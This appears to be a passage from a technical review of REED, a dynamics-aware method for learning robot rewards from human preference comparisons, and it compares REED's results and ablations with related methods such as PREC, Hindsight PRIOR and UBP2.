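Normalised return is averaged over all of training, so an agent trained with REED could score lower here than one trained with PEBBLE and still walk equally well by the end. Metcalf and colleagues plot learning curves for every setting and describe REED as consistently ahead of the baselines on locomotion, but that description applies to methods given equal numbers of comparisons. They give no table of final returns, so readers have to judge from the plots whether an agent with 50 comparisons eventually catches up with one given 500. Even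 if it does, the result would be weaker than the abstract suggests, because the agent with 50 comparisons would have taken longer to reach the same performance.

On the walker, REED's lead over PEBBLE shrinks as comparisons accumulate, from 0.41 at 50 comparisons to 0.16 at 500 and 0.05 at 1,000. On the cheetah, the lead has almost disappeared by 200. Theory predicts a shrinking advantage, but the measure also contributes, because as PEBBLE approaches the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, REED has little room to score higher.

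The quadruped results are different, with REED leading by 0.54 at 500 comparisons and still by 0.36 at 2,000. Metcalf and colleagues say that harder tasks benefit most, and the quadruped is the most complicated of the three robots (they gave its state embedding 78 dimensions, compared with 20 for the walker). Their claim is plausible, but three locomotion tasks are too few to establish a trend.

Some of these numbers look unreliable. REED's score on the quadruped falls from 0.83 to 0.67 when the teacher gives twice as many answers, which suggests 0.83 came from a lucky set of runs. In the walker results for 1,000 comparisons, the distillation and contrastive versions have identical means and standard deviations for all six teachers. One row is probably a copy of the other, so the 0.90 in the table may be listed under the wrong loss.

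### On the robot arm, the architecture explains the gain

REED's *fusion network* encodes the state and the action separately. To check whether REED's gains come from this network, Metcalf and colleagues also ran PEBBLE with it but without the prediction objective.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | Fusion network only | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
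| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 250 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Button press | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Button press | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Sweep into | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
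| Sweep into | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the locomotion tasks, the fusion network alone performs about as well as PEBBLE, and slightly worse on the walker. Adding the prediction objective improves performance substantially, which suggests that the gain comes from the objective rather than the architecture. Metcalf and colleagues did not run this control on the cheetah or with fewer than 250 comparisons, but an architecture that doesn't help at 250 is unlikely to account for a threefold improvement at 50.

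The results differ on the arm tasks. On button press, the fusion network without any prediction beats REED at all four budgets. With 2,500 comparisons it scores 0.58, against 0.49 for REED and 0.37 for PEBBLE. The architecture alone therefore accounts for all of REED's improvement over PEBBLE, which would look like an effect of dynamics if only those two methods were compared.

Results on the sweep into task are less one-sided, with REED ahead only at 10,000 comparisons. When scores are averaged over all six teachers rather than taken from the oracle alone, the fusion network leads REED in six of the eight arm settings.

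Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the fusion network has no meaningful effect and generally performs about as well as PEBBLE or slightly worse. Their results support this for the walker and quadruped but not for the arm. They don't explain why separate encoders would help on the arm.

The difference between 0.58 and 0.49 is less than one standard error, too small to show that predicting the next state does harm. The experiment does, however, rule out using the state-vector results on the arm as evidence for dynamics-awareness.

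REED also does not look especially strong against rival methods on the arm. It beats RUNE in all four settings of the main table and MRN in three, but it beats SURF only on button press with 2,500 comparisons, though SURF's lead in the other three settings is tiny.

### Learning from images

A reward model given only images must learn to locate the robot's limbs as well as learn the teacher's preferences. Unlabelled experience should help most here, and PEBBLE does poorly without it. On the walker, it scored 0.06 with 50 comparisons and only 0.11 with 1,000.

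| Task | PEBBLE, 50 | REED, 50 | PEBBLE, 500 | REED, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.06 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.11 | 0.57–0.58 |
| Quadruped | 0.28 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.23 | 0.71–0.73 |
| Cheetah | 0.01 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12–0.23 |

The ranges cover REED's two losses. Here, REED with 50 comparisons beats PEBBLE with 500 or even 1,000 on every task. But PEBBLE is a weak baseline here because it barely learns to walk. REED's walker scores at most 0.28 with 50 comparisons, and the cheetah hardly runs with any method. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that PEBBLE cannot learn a reasonable reward from images on the cheetah or sweep into tasks, and that REED inherits this problem.

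(In the text they put PEBBLE's quadruped score at 36% with 500 comparisons, while their table has 23%. REED's 53% with 50 comparisons is higher than either.)

With images, REED also improved every arm task. The scores below are averages over the four budgets from 2,500 to 20,000 comparisons.

| Task | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
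| Sweep into | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Drawer open | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Drawer close | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Window open | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Door open | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

On button press, REED with 2,500 comparisons performs about as well as PEBBLE with 10,000. The image results are better evidence than the state-vector results, because REED helps on all six tasks. However, Metcalf and colleagues did not test the fusion network alone on the arm tasks with images, so the architecture may again account for some of the improvement.

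### An encoder that learns from images but not from actions

To test whether any extra training on the replay buffer would help, even if it didn't involve dynamics, Metcalf and colleagues replaced next-state prediction with *image augmentation*. They took an image from the buffer, made a second version with slight random jitter and cropping, and trained the encoder to give both versions similar embeddings. This control uses the fusion network and the distillation loss, so it is most comparable to the distillation version of REED.

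| Task | Method | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | PEBBLE | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Walker | Augmentation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Walker | REED, distillation | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Quadruped | Augmentation | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped | REED, distillation | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

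With 50 comparisons, augmentation did not improve the walker's score, while REED tripled it. With 1,000 comparisons, augmentation quadrupled PEBBLE's score. Augmentation taught the encoder to recognise postures, but the reward model apparently still needed many labels to map them to rewards. On the quadruped, augmentation achieved more than half of REED's improvement with 50 comparisons and nearly all of it with 500. On the cheetah, where every score was below 0.25, augmentation averaged 0.09 over the five budgets, compared with 0.10 for distillation REED.

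Metcalf and colleagues conclude that encoding dynamics causes REED's gains. The walker results make this likely, but encoding dynamics is not the only difference between REED and the augmentation control. Augmentation trains only the state encoder, so the three large layers that combine the state with the action learn from the comparisons alone. REED trains those layers on every transition, so some of its advantage could come from training more of the network.

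A stricter control would keep all of REED but pair each state and action with the wrong next state, or hide the action from the predictor. The network would then get the same amount of training but could learn less about what actions do. Running this control on state vectors would also help, because the augmentation control covers only images, while REED's best-known results come from state vectors.

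### Teachers who get answers wrong

Real people make mistakes, so it matters whether REED keeps its advantage when the feedback contains errors. The table gives scores with 50 comparisons for PEBBLE, then contrastive REED.

| Task | Oracle | Mistake (10% wrong) | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.21 → 0.62 | 0.22 → 0.44 | 0.18 → 0.54 |
| Quadruped | 0.38 → 0.83 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.62 |
| Cheetah | 0.35 → 0.70 | 0.26 → 0.51 | 0.24 → 0.66 |

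REED with either unreliable teacher did better than PEBBLE with a perfect teacher on all three robots. This is encouraging for anyone planning to use human feedback.

At 50 comparisons, REED's improvement was larger with wrong labels than with the oracle only on the cheetah with the noisy teacher. The mistake teacher roughly halved the improvement on the walker and cut it from 0.45 to 0.09 on the quadruped. These results mostly contradict Metcalf and colleagues' claim that the benefits are especially pronounced when labels are wrong.

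The results support the claim more strongly at larger budgets, at least for the noisy teacher. On the quadruped with 1,000 comparisons, REED improved on PEBBLE by 0.35 with the noisy teacher and by 0.24 with the oracle.

The mistake teacher remains a problem even with many comparisons. On the quadruped, contrastive REED rose only from 0.49 to 0.70 as the number of comparisons increased from 50 to 2,000, while it reached 1.30 with the oracle. On the cheetah with 500 comparisons, REED did worse than PEBBLE (0.72 against 0.84).

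This makes sense if REED's features spread each label over many similar state-action pairs, which would amplify both the benefit of correct labels and the harm of wrong ones. The noisy teacher's errors do little harm because, unlike the mistake teacher's, they mostly occur when the two behaviors being compared are almost equally good.

### Weak results with PrefPPO

Metcalf and colleagues got mixed results when they added REED to PrefPPO, the on-policy method. If dynamics-aware features are generally useful, they should also help when the policy learns by a different algorithm.

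| Task | Comparisons | PrefPPO | With distillation | With contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Walker | 200 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Cheetah | 200 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Quadruped | 200 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These scores probably take an agent trained with PPO on the true reward as their reference, so they say nothing about whether PrefPPO beats PEBBLE. (PrefPPO's walker scores are higher than PEBBLE's, although Metcalf and colleagues left it out of the image experiments because it performed poorly.)

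On the walker with 200 comparisons, REED lowered PrefPPO's score from 0.93 to 0.78, a drop of more than four standard errors. Averaged over all six teachers, the score also fell, from 0.88 to 0.77 with distillation and 0.80 with the contrastive loss. On the arm tasks, where PrefPPO scored below 0.2, REED made little difference.

The repetitive experience that Metcalf and colleagues blame could explain the small gains, but it does not easily explain the clear loss on the walker or the large gains on the quadruped. Whatever the cause, REED's benefit depends on the algorithm that trains the policy, and most of the evidence for that benefit comes from experiments with PEBBLE.

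### Steadier rewards

Metcalf and colleagues used the walker and the quadruped to test their hypothesis that REED gives steadier rewards. After every update of the reward model, they recorded the reward for each transition in the buffer, then measured how much each transition's reward varied across updates. Rewards from distillation REED varied less than PEBBLE's when there were few comparisons, but there was little difference with 500 or more.

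Steadiness alone is weak evidence that a reward is good, because a collapsed encoder would produce very steady rewards too. On these two tasks the policies also improved, so collapse does not explain the steadiness.

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that REED's steadier rewards partly explain its better policies, and they note that REED's and PEBBLE's policies also perform more similarly at 500 comparisons and above. This fits the walker but not the quadruped, where REED scored 1.10 and PEBBLE 0.56 with 500 comparisons. The two methods' rewards were equally steady there, so REED's must have been better in some other way.

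### Training a new policy on the finished reward

A reward model can look good because it happened to guide one policy well at each stage of that policy's training. To test the reward separately from that training process, Metcalf and colleagues froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch with soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm PEBBLE uses. They compared the new policy with one trained on the true reward and with the original policy, which had learned alongside the reward.

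New policies did better on REED's frozen rewards than on PEBBLE's. REED's advantage is therefore at least partly in the reward itself.

On the walker, the new policy usually did slightly worse than the original one for both methods. The exception was REED with 200 comparisons. Metcalf and colleagues interpret the worse performance as over-fitting, because the reward works best on the transitions it was trained on.

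On the quadruped, the new policy matched the original with 200 comparisons and beat it with more. It also learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward, which surprised Metcalf and colleagues. With PEBBLE's frozen rewards, the new policy did worse than the original, equally well or better depending on the number of comparisons, with no consistent pattern.

The surprising quadruped result helps explain the scores above 1 in the earlier tables. The new policies started from scratch, without the head start that PEBBLE's exploration phase might have given the earlier learned-reward agents, so the learned reward itself must be easier to learn from. It may, for example, give the robot more credit for partial progress towards standing up than the true reward does, although Metcalf and colleagues did not examine the cause.

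### Comparisons with later methods

Metcalf and colleagues ran the comparisons of REED with SURF, RUNE and MRN themselves and tuned only REED. They point out that the four methods are complementary. For example, REED could supply the features while SURF adds labels and RUNE guides exploration. They did not test any combination, so it is unknown whether the gains would add up. Some overlap is likely because SURF and REED both use unlabelled experience.

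*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) presents another method that draws on dynamics and tests it on the same two suites, but does not compare it with REED, even though it shares an author with the REED paper. The baselines were PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN. Compared with them, the method recovered on average 15% more reward on DeepMind Control and 20% more on Meta-World, and it reached an 80% success rate on Meta-World with as little as half the feedback.

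Comparing the two methods' percentage gains also can't show which is better. REED's gains range from a tripled score on the walker with 50 comparisons to nothing on button press with 10,000, so its average gain depends mostly on which tasks and feedback budgets are included. A fair ranking would require testing both methods in the same runs and tuning each with equal effort.

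## Other designs that bring dynamics into reward learning

REED uses unlabelled transitions to train the features from which it computes the reward. Other designs train on the same kind of data but use the result to spread the credit for a preference over the steps of a segment, plan the robot's movements, or generate the clips that the teacher compares. Only designs that change the reward model's features test REED's central idea.

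### PREC: one frozen encoder for many users

US regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons. If a company adapted each powered exoskeleton to its wearer, it would have to repeat both for every customer's policy, which would be impractical. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose learning a few policies, each for a group of people with similar preferences. Their method, PREC (Preference-based REward Clustering), works from a fixed dataset.

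1. An encoder turns a state and an action into 128 features, and a predictor uses these to estimate the change in state. Both train on the pooled trajectories of all users, without the labels.
2. The program discards the predictor and freezes the encoder.
3. Each group of users gets its own small reward network on top of the encoder. It trains on labels that call a single segment good or bad.
4. The program moves each user to the group whose reward best explains that user's labels. It repeats steps 3 and 4 eight times.
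5. A standard offline algorithm trains one policy for each group.

Kim and colleagues name the encoder after SPR, the Atari method that REED also adapts, but they train it to predict the raw change in state, which removes the risk of collapse. Metcalf and colleagues tested only embedding targets, so PREC provides some evidence that simpler targets also work for reward learning.

A good-or-bad label needs a different formula from a comparison. PREC averages the predicted rewards over the $T$ steps of a segment and converts the average into a probability:

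$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar r}}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r(s_t,a_t).$$

Unlike a comparison, this label gives information about the absolute level of the reward, because an average above zero means "probably good".

Assigning a user to a group takes far fewer labels than learning a reward. Suppose one group's reward gives each of a user's 50 labels a probability of 0.7, while another's gives 0.6. Together, the labels are then $(0.7/0.6)^{50} \approx 2{,}200$ times as probable under the first reward, so they identify the right group almost with certainty. The user then benefits from a reward trained on everyone else's labels too.

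Step 3 also trains each group's reward on labels from users outside the group, at 5% of the normal weight. This keeps the rewards for small groups from overfitting.

The experiments used 30 scripted users and four simulated robots. The users differed in how they weighted three aspects of behaviour. For the one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker, these were energy efficiency, steady posture and regular gait. Kim and colleagues replaced the encoder with an ordinary network not trained on prediction to measure what the encoder contributes. The table gives the mean utility, where utility is a user's own score (from 0 to 1) for the behaviour of their group's policy.

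| Robot | Labels per user | Ordinary encoder | Predictive encoder | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 0.643 | 0.766 | 19% |
| Walker2d | 50 | 0.512 | 0.577 | 13% |
| Ant | 100 | 0.417 | 0.468 | 12% |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 0.784 | 0.798 | 2% |

The predictive encoder helped on all four robots and raised the average utility of the worst-off 30% of users on each. But the size of the hopper's gain depends partly on how PREC trains its groups. When each group learned only from its own members, the encoder raised the hopper's score from 0.680 to 0.747, about half the improvement in the table.

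The gains are much smaller than REED's tripled score on the walker, but PREC also had far more labels for each reward. Thirty users gave 50 labels each, for a total of 1,500. Kim and colleagues split the users into two, three or five groups, which leaves 300 to 750 labels per group. HalfCheetah had twice as many labels and gained least, which would fit an advantage that fades as labels increase, but Ant had as many labels as HalfCheetah and gained about as much as the walker.

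PREC's reward networks are also larger than REED's linear head, which has 257 weights. Each network has two hidden layers and about 33,000 weights, and PREC averages three of them per group. Even with the encoder frozen, PREC has to fit many more weights to the labels than REED does.

Kim and colleagues say they trained the encoder on the users' own trajectories, without the labels. If this means only the labelled segments, the hopper's encoder was trained on at most 75,000 transitions. The improvement would then come from the prediction objective rather than from additional data.

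On the hopper, they also varied the number of labels per user from 10 to 500. PREC, which groups users, did much better than a separate reward for each user when there were 50 labels or fewer, but separate rewards had a higher mean utility at 500. They did not repeat the encoder comparison for each number of labels, so we can't tell whether the encoder's advantage fades as labels increase.

### DROPJ: a reward that reads a world model's memory

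A world model that predicts what a camera will show next already contains features shaped by dynamics. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) compute a reward from such features in a method called DROPJ. They test it mainly on a driving game in which the agent sees the track from above.

Their world model has two parts. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short vector from which it can reconstruct the image. A recurrent network, which carries a memory vector from one step to the next, predicts the next compressed image from the current one and the action. Both train on 600 recorded games without rewards.

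The reward model receives the compressed image, the memory vector and the action. The memory vector, like REED's features, is learned through temporal prediction, while the compressed image is learned only through reconstruction. Reward training does not update the world model, so it acts as another frozen encoder.

A person drives inside the world model for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The program cuts these drives into segments and shows them in pairs for comparison. Giving 500 comparisons took about an hour. The car then drives by planning: it generates random sequences of actions, simulates each in the world model and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

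Real people gave the feedback, although most of it came from a single labeller. In some episodes, the car scored nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. When the labeller also marked unsafe clips, and training gave those answers more weight, the car spent less time on the grass but earned a lower return.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested weaker world models. With 25 recorded games instead of 600, the car still drove surprisingly well, and the version trained with safety marks lost very little. With ten games, performance fell sharply because the car could no longer plan well. This experiment can't isolate the value of the features because the world model also supplies the clips and the plans. Training the same reward on an ordinary image encoder, with the same planner and clips, would isolate it.

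Kazantzidis and colleagues cite a much larger world model, V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of video and then on robot data. A reward based on such a model could draw on far more experience than one robot's replay buffer holds, but DROPJ's results come from a small model trained on a single game.

### Bayesian REX: thousands of rewards on fixed features

The idea of putting a linear reward on top of separately trained features is older than REED. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) sets out a method called Bayesian REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations. It trains a network on auxiliary tasks, freezes everything except the last layer and treats that layer's weights $w$ as unknown. Instead of finding one best set of weights, it samples many that could explain the preferences:

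$$P(w \mid \text{preferences}) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{i} P(\text{preference}_i \mid w).$$

The sampler starts from random weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that makes the weights more probable. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weights' probability to the current weights' probability. Over many steps, it visits each region of possible weights in proportion to that region's probability.

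This would be very slow if each proposal required running a deep network on every demonstration. With frozen features, the program can add up each demonstration's features once and store the total, $\Phi$. The demonstration's predicted return under any weights $w$ is then $w^\top\Phi$. The later version, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), reports that an ordinary laptop generated 100,000 possible rewards for an Atari game from 66 preference labels in about five minutes.

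The 2020 paper also explains that an encoder trained only to rank a few demonstrations may over-fit them and miss features that matter to the true reward. Bayesian REX therefore trains its encoder on the rankings and self-supervised tasks together, then freezes it. The data for these tasks comes from the demonstrations, so the encoder lacks the large store of additional experience that REED's encoder learns from. Bayesian REX's features also describe only the state, so two actions in the same state receive the same reward.

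The sampled rewards differ where the labels don't determine the reward. With REED's 50 comparisons, they would differ widely along most directions in feature space. REED's ensemble of three reward models estimates the same uncertainty much more roughly. If REED's encoder were frozen, sampling thousands of linear heads would take little compute, and engineers could check how a policy performs under the less favourable ones.

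### Hindsight PRIOR: dividing credit among the steps

A comparison doesn't show which step the teacher liked. Verma and Metcalf's method, Hindsight PRIOR, uses dynamics to guess. It adds a term to the reward network's loss without changing the network's architecture.

A transformer trained on the replay buffer predicts the next state from all the states and actions so far in a segment. To do this, it computes *attention weights*, which determine how much each earlier step contributes to the prediction. Verma and Metcalf treat steps with large weights as important, assuming that people attend to similar steps when they judge a segment.

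Write $\alpha_t$ for the weight of step $t$, $\hat r_t$ for its predicted reward and $\hat G$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over the segment. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{comparisons}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2.$$

For example, suppose a reward model gives each of four steps a reward of 2, for a total of 8. If the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the targets become 0.8, 0.8, 4.8 and 1.6. The total is still 8, so the targets would shift credit towards the third step without changing the predicted preference.

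Attention weights are never negative, so the extra term's targets all have the same sign within a segment. If a walker stumbles in an otherwise good clip and the transformer attends to the stumble, the extra term pushes the stumble's reward up, and only the comparisons can correct this.

The agent also can't learn a task from the extra term alone. A reward of zero at every step satisfies the term perfectly, since the total and all the targets are then zero. When Verma and Metcalf made $\lambda$ so large that the comparisons hardly mattered, the agent learned nothing.

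Tests of the method used perfect simulated teachers and five random seeds. The table gives normalised returns for the first three tasks and normalised success rates for the robot arm. Its third column has the best score among SURF, RUNE and MRN.

| Task | PEBBLE | Best other baseline | Hindsight PRIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.46 | 0.66 (SURF) | 0.60 |
| Cheetah | 0.33 | 0.46 (MRN) | 0.51 |
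| Quadruped | 0.66 | 0.64 (SURF) | 0.65 |
| Window open | 0.40 | 0.45 (SURF) | 0.55 |
| Door open | 0.62 | 0.55 (SURF) | 0.65 |
| Drawer open | 0.59 | 0.59 (SURF and RUNE) | 0.68 |
| Sweep into | 0.51 | 0.62 (MRN) | 0.69 |
| Button press | 0.65 | 0.67 (RUNE) | 0.69 |
| Door unlock | 0.62 | 0.64 (SURF) | 0.68 |

Hindsight PRIOR scored highest on all six arm tasks, where REED's state-vector results were weakest. Verma and Metcalf write that it matches or exceeds the baselines on every task, but SURF scored higher on the walker. On the quadruped, Hindsight PRIOR scored about the same as PEBBLE.

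When every step had the same weight instead of its attention weight, the method performed about as well as PEBBLE, or slightly better on some tasks. So most of the benefit comes from favouring particular steps.

Another control bears directly on REED. Verma and Metcalf removed the credit term and trained the reward network's features with a *bisimulation* loss instead. For two states with embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$, predicted rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, and predicted next embeddings $z'_i$ and $z'_j$, the loss is

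$$\big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\lVert z'_i - z'_j\rVert\big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. It makes the features of two states similar when their rewards are similar and similar states follow them. This version improved only marginally on PEBBLE and did worse than Hindsight PRIOR.

The result is weak evidence against dynamics-aware features in general, because the bisimulation loss relies on predicted rewards. These are mostly wrong early in training, so the loss pushes the features towards an arbitrary structure. REED's prediction loss doesn't use rewards, so comparing Hindsight PRIOR with REED's objective would have been more informative. The two methods could also work together, since REED changes the features and Hindsight PRIOR changes how credit is assigned.

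Combining methods doesn't always help. Verma and Metcalf added SURF's extra labels to Hindsight PRIOR and found no real gain over Hindsight PRIOR alone.

### MoP-RL: planning and asking questions inside a learned simulator

A model that predicts the next state can also replace the environment. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) first train such a model, then use it to choose actions and to create clips for the teacher. Their method, MoP-RL, is mainly meant to avoid risky or expensive robot trials.

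At each step, the program samples many action sequences, simulates them with the dynamics model and scores them with the learned reward. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan. Early rounds produce poor plans and later rounds produce good ones, so the program already has a varied set of simulated clips to show the teacher. It selects the pairs for which the teacher's answers should reveal most about the reward.

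The dynamics model also provides training data that people don't have to label. Given a few imperfect demonstrations, the program trains a policy to imitate them and runs it in simulation with different amounts of random noise. It then compares the runs by assuming that less noise means better behaviour.

Liu and colleagues gave MoP-RL and PEBBLE the same number of simulated comparisons, then counted the rollouts (complete runs in the real environment) each used. The table shows results for MoP-RL without demonstrations. In the itch-scratching task, a robot arm must press gently on a person's arm, and rewards closer to zero are better.

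| Task | Comparisons | Method | Rollouts before feedback | Rollouts during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, coordinates | 60 | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, images | 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, images | 1,000 | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Itch scratching | 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Reward −46.1 |
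| Itch scratching | 80 | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Reward −26.9 |

MoP-RL needed far fewer rollouts once feedback began. But in the simple maze it used 1,030 rollouts in total, compared with PEBBLE's 350, because it had to train its dynamics model first. Liu and colleagues point out that one dynamics model can serve many users, so the extra rollouts matter less for a robot that must learn several people's preferences. MoP-RL's clearest success was in the image maze, where it did better with fewer rollouts overall. Ten demonstrations raised its success rate to 69%.

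The reward model is a separate network that learns only from comparisons, including those generated from demonstrations, so none of this makes it dynamics-aware. Better planning can still help it indirectly by providing more useful clips.

Creating clips can be slow. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested ReQueST, an earlier method that designs informative clips by gradient descent inside a world model, on their driving game. Each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute, so the user had to wait about four hours for the clips used to train its safest model. Clips from five minutes of human driving inside the world model led to higher returns, although the difference was weakly significant ($p = 0.06$).

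### UBP2: exploring where the models are uncertain

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also plans with a learned dynamics model, but learns it from scratch alongside the reward. Because it has no earlier experience to draw on, its planner seeks out situations where the models are still uncertain.

UBP2 trains ensembles of dynamics, reward and value models, and treats disagreement within an ensemble as uncertainty. For a plan of $H$ steps, usually 7 or 11, the score is

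$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\hat q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big).$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\hat q_H$ is the estimated value of continuing from the end of the plan, and the three $\sigma$ terms are the uncertainties about reward, dynamics and value. A plan can score well either because its predicted reward and value are high or because the models are uncertain about it and could learn from it. RUNE's bonus covers only uncertainty about the reward. Once the comparison budget runs out, UBP2 stops planning and uses a learned policy.

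The tests covered ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with 500 to 10,000 simulated comparisons each. The table gives success rates averaged over training and over the ten tasks.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5% |
| Without the value bonus | 74.3% |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
| Without its rule for choosing questions | 69.3% |
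| Planning only, without any of the four | 62.6% |
| MRN | 61.6% |
| RUNE | 60.8% |

On its own, planning with a dynamics model hardly improved on the model-free methods. Almost all of UBP2's advantage came from exploration and the choice of questions, and the bonus for uncertain dynamics contributed more than the one for uncertain rewards. On the "sweep into" task, planning alone succeeded 1% of the time, while UBP2 succeeded 36% of the time and RUNE about as often.

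When choosing which pairs to ask about, UBP2 favours those with a high predicted probability that the first segment is better, and adds a bonus for disagreement about that probability. On difficult arm tasks, this worked better than selecting by disagreement alone, as REED does, so it may be worth testing in REED.

Nabail and colleagues also prove that, under strong assumptions, UBP2's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as the agent gains experience. One assumption is that the reward model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The proof doesn't establish how many comparisons that would take, so it gives no guarantee when feedback is scarce.

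In a smaller experiment, the agent learned from images through DINOv2, a large pretrained image encoder. UBP2 beat the model-free methods on the walker but lost to them on the cheetah. DINOv2 learned from still images, so its features don't encode what actions do. The experiment included no other encoder, so it doesn't show how much the pretrained features contributed.

### EARS: few features, and no transitions at all

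*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) reduces the number of unknowns in the reward without using dynamics. In its method, EARS, two language models exchange messages about a task and write a small set of features as code. For a pandemic policy, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The reward is a weighted sum of the features.

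To learn the weights, the program generates hypothetical trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from a plausible range. It then presents two combinations for comparison, such as few critical cases under a long strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. Many combinations may be physically impossible, but a preference between them still gives information about the weights.

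With 1,000 to 2,000 simulated preferences, EARS usually ranked real trajectories more accurately than rewards that a language model wrote directly. It also needed substantially fewer preferences than a neural reward model trained on real trajectories. These results support the argument that learning fewer unknown weights takes fewer labels, and show that the features needn't come from predicting the next state.

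However, the comparison favours EARS in one respect. The true reward can't score an invented trajectory, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a substitute teacher that uses the features. They fitted it to the correct ranking of the same 500 real trajectories they later used to test the learned rewards. Some information about the test could therefore have reached EARS through the teacher's answers.

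Another experiment avoids this problem by using a language model as the teacher, guided by a written description of the goals. On one version of an insulin-dosing task, the rank correlation with the true reward was 0.85 for EARS and 0.27 for a reward written directly from the same description, but on one version of a traffic task, EARS did worse than the directly written reward.

### Which designs share REED's mechanism

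The table shows where each design uses what it learns without labels.

| Design | Trained on unlabelled data | Where the result enters | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | Encoder that predicts state changes | Reward features | 50 or 100 simulated labels per user |
| DROPJ | World model of images | Reward features, clips and planning | 500 human comparisons |
| Bayesian REX | Encoder, on self-supervised tasks | Reward features | 66 preference labels |
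| Hindsight PRIOR | Transformer that predicts states | Credit for each step | 100 to 10,000 simulated comparisons |
| MoP-RL | Dynamics model | Clips and planning | 60 to 1,000 simulated comparisons |
| UBP2 | Ensemble of dynamics models | Exploration and planning | 500 to 10,000 simulated comparisons |
| EARS | Nothing | – | 1,000 to 2,000 simulated preferences |

PREC and DROPJ share REED's mechanism, because both compute the reward from features trained to predict what happens next. Bayesian REX has the same structure, but its encoder also learns from the preferences and has little training data beyond the ranked demonstrations. Hindsight PRIOR, MoP-RL and UBP2 share REED's data but not its mechanism, so their reward networks still have to learn features from the comparisons. EARS shares neither the data nor the mechanism.

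Of these designs, only PREC comes with an experiment that removes just the predictive encoder. This makes PREC the best support for REED's mechanism from outside Apple, although its users are simulated and its gains range from 2% to 19%. Good results from Hindsight PRIOR or UBP2 show that transitions are useful for reward learning, but they are not evidence that predictive features help the reward model.

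## Preferences about things the dynamics do not reveal

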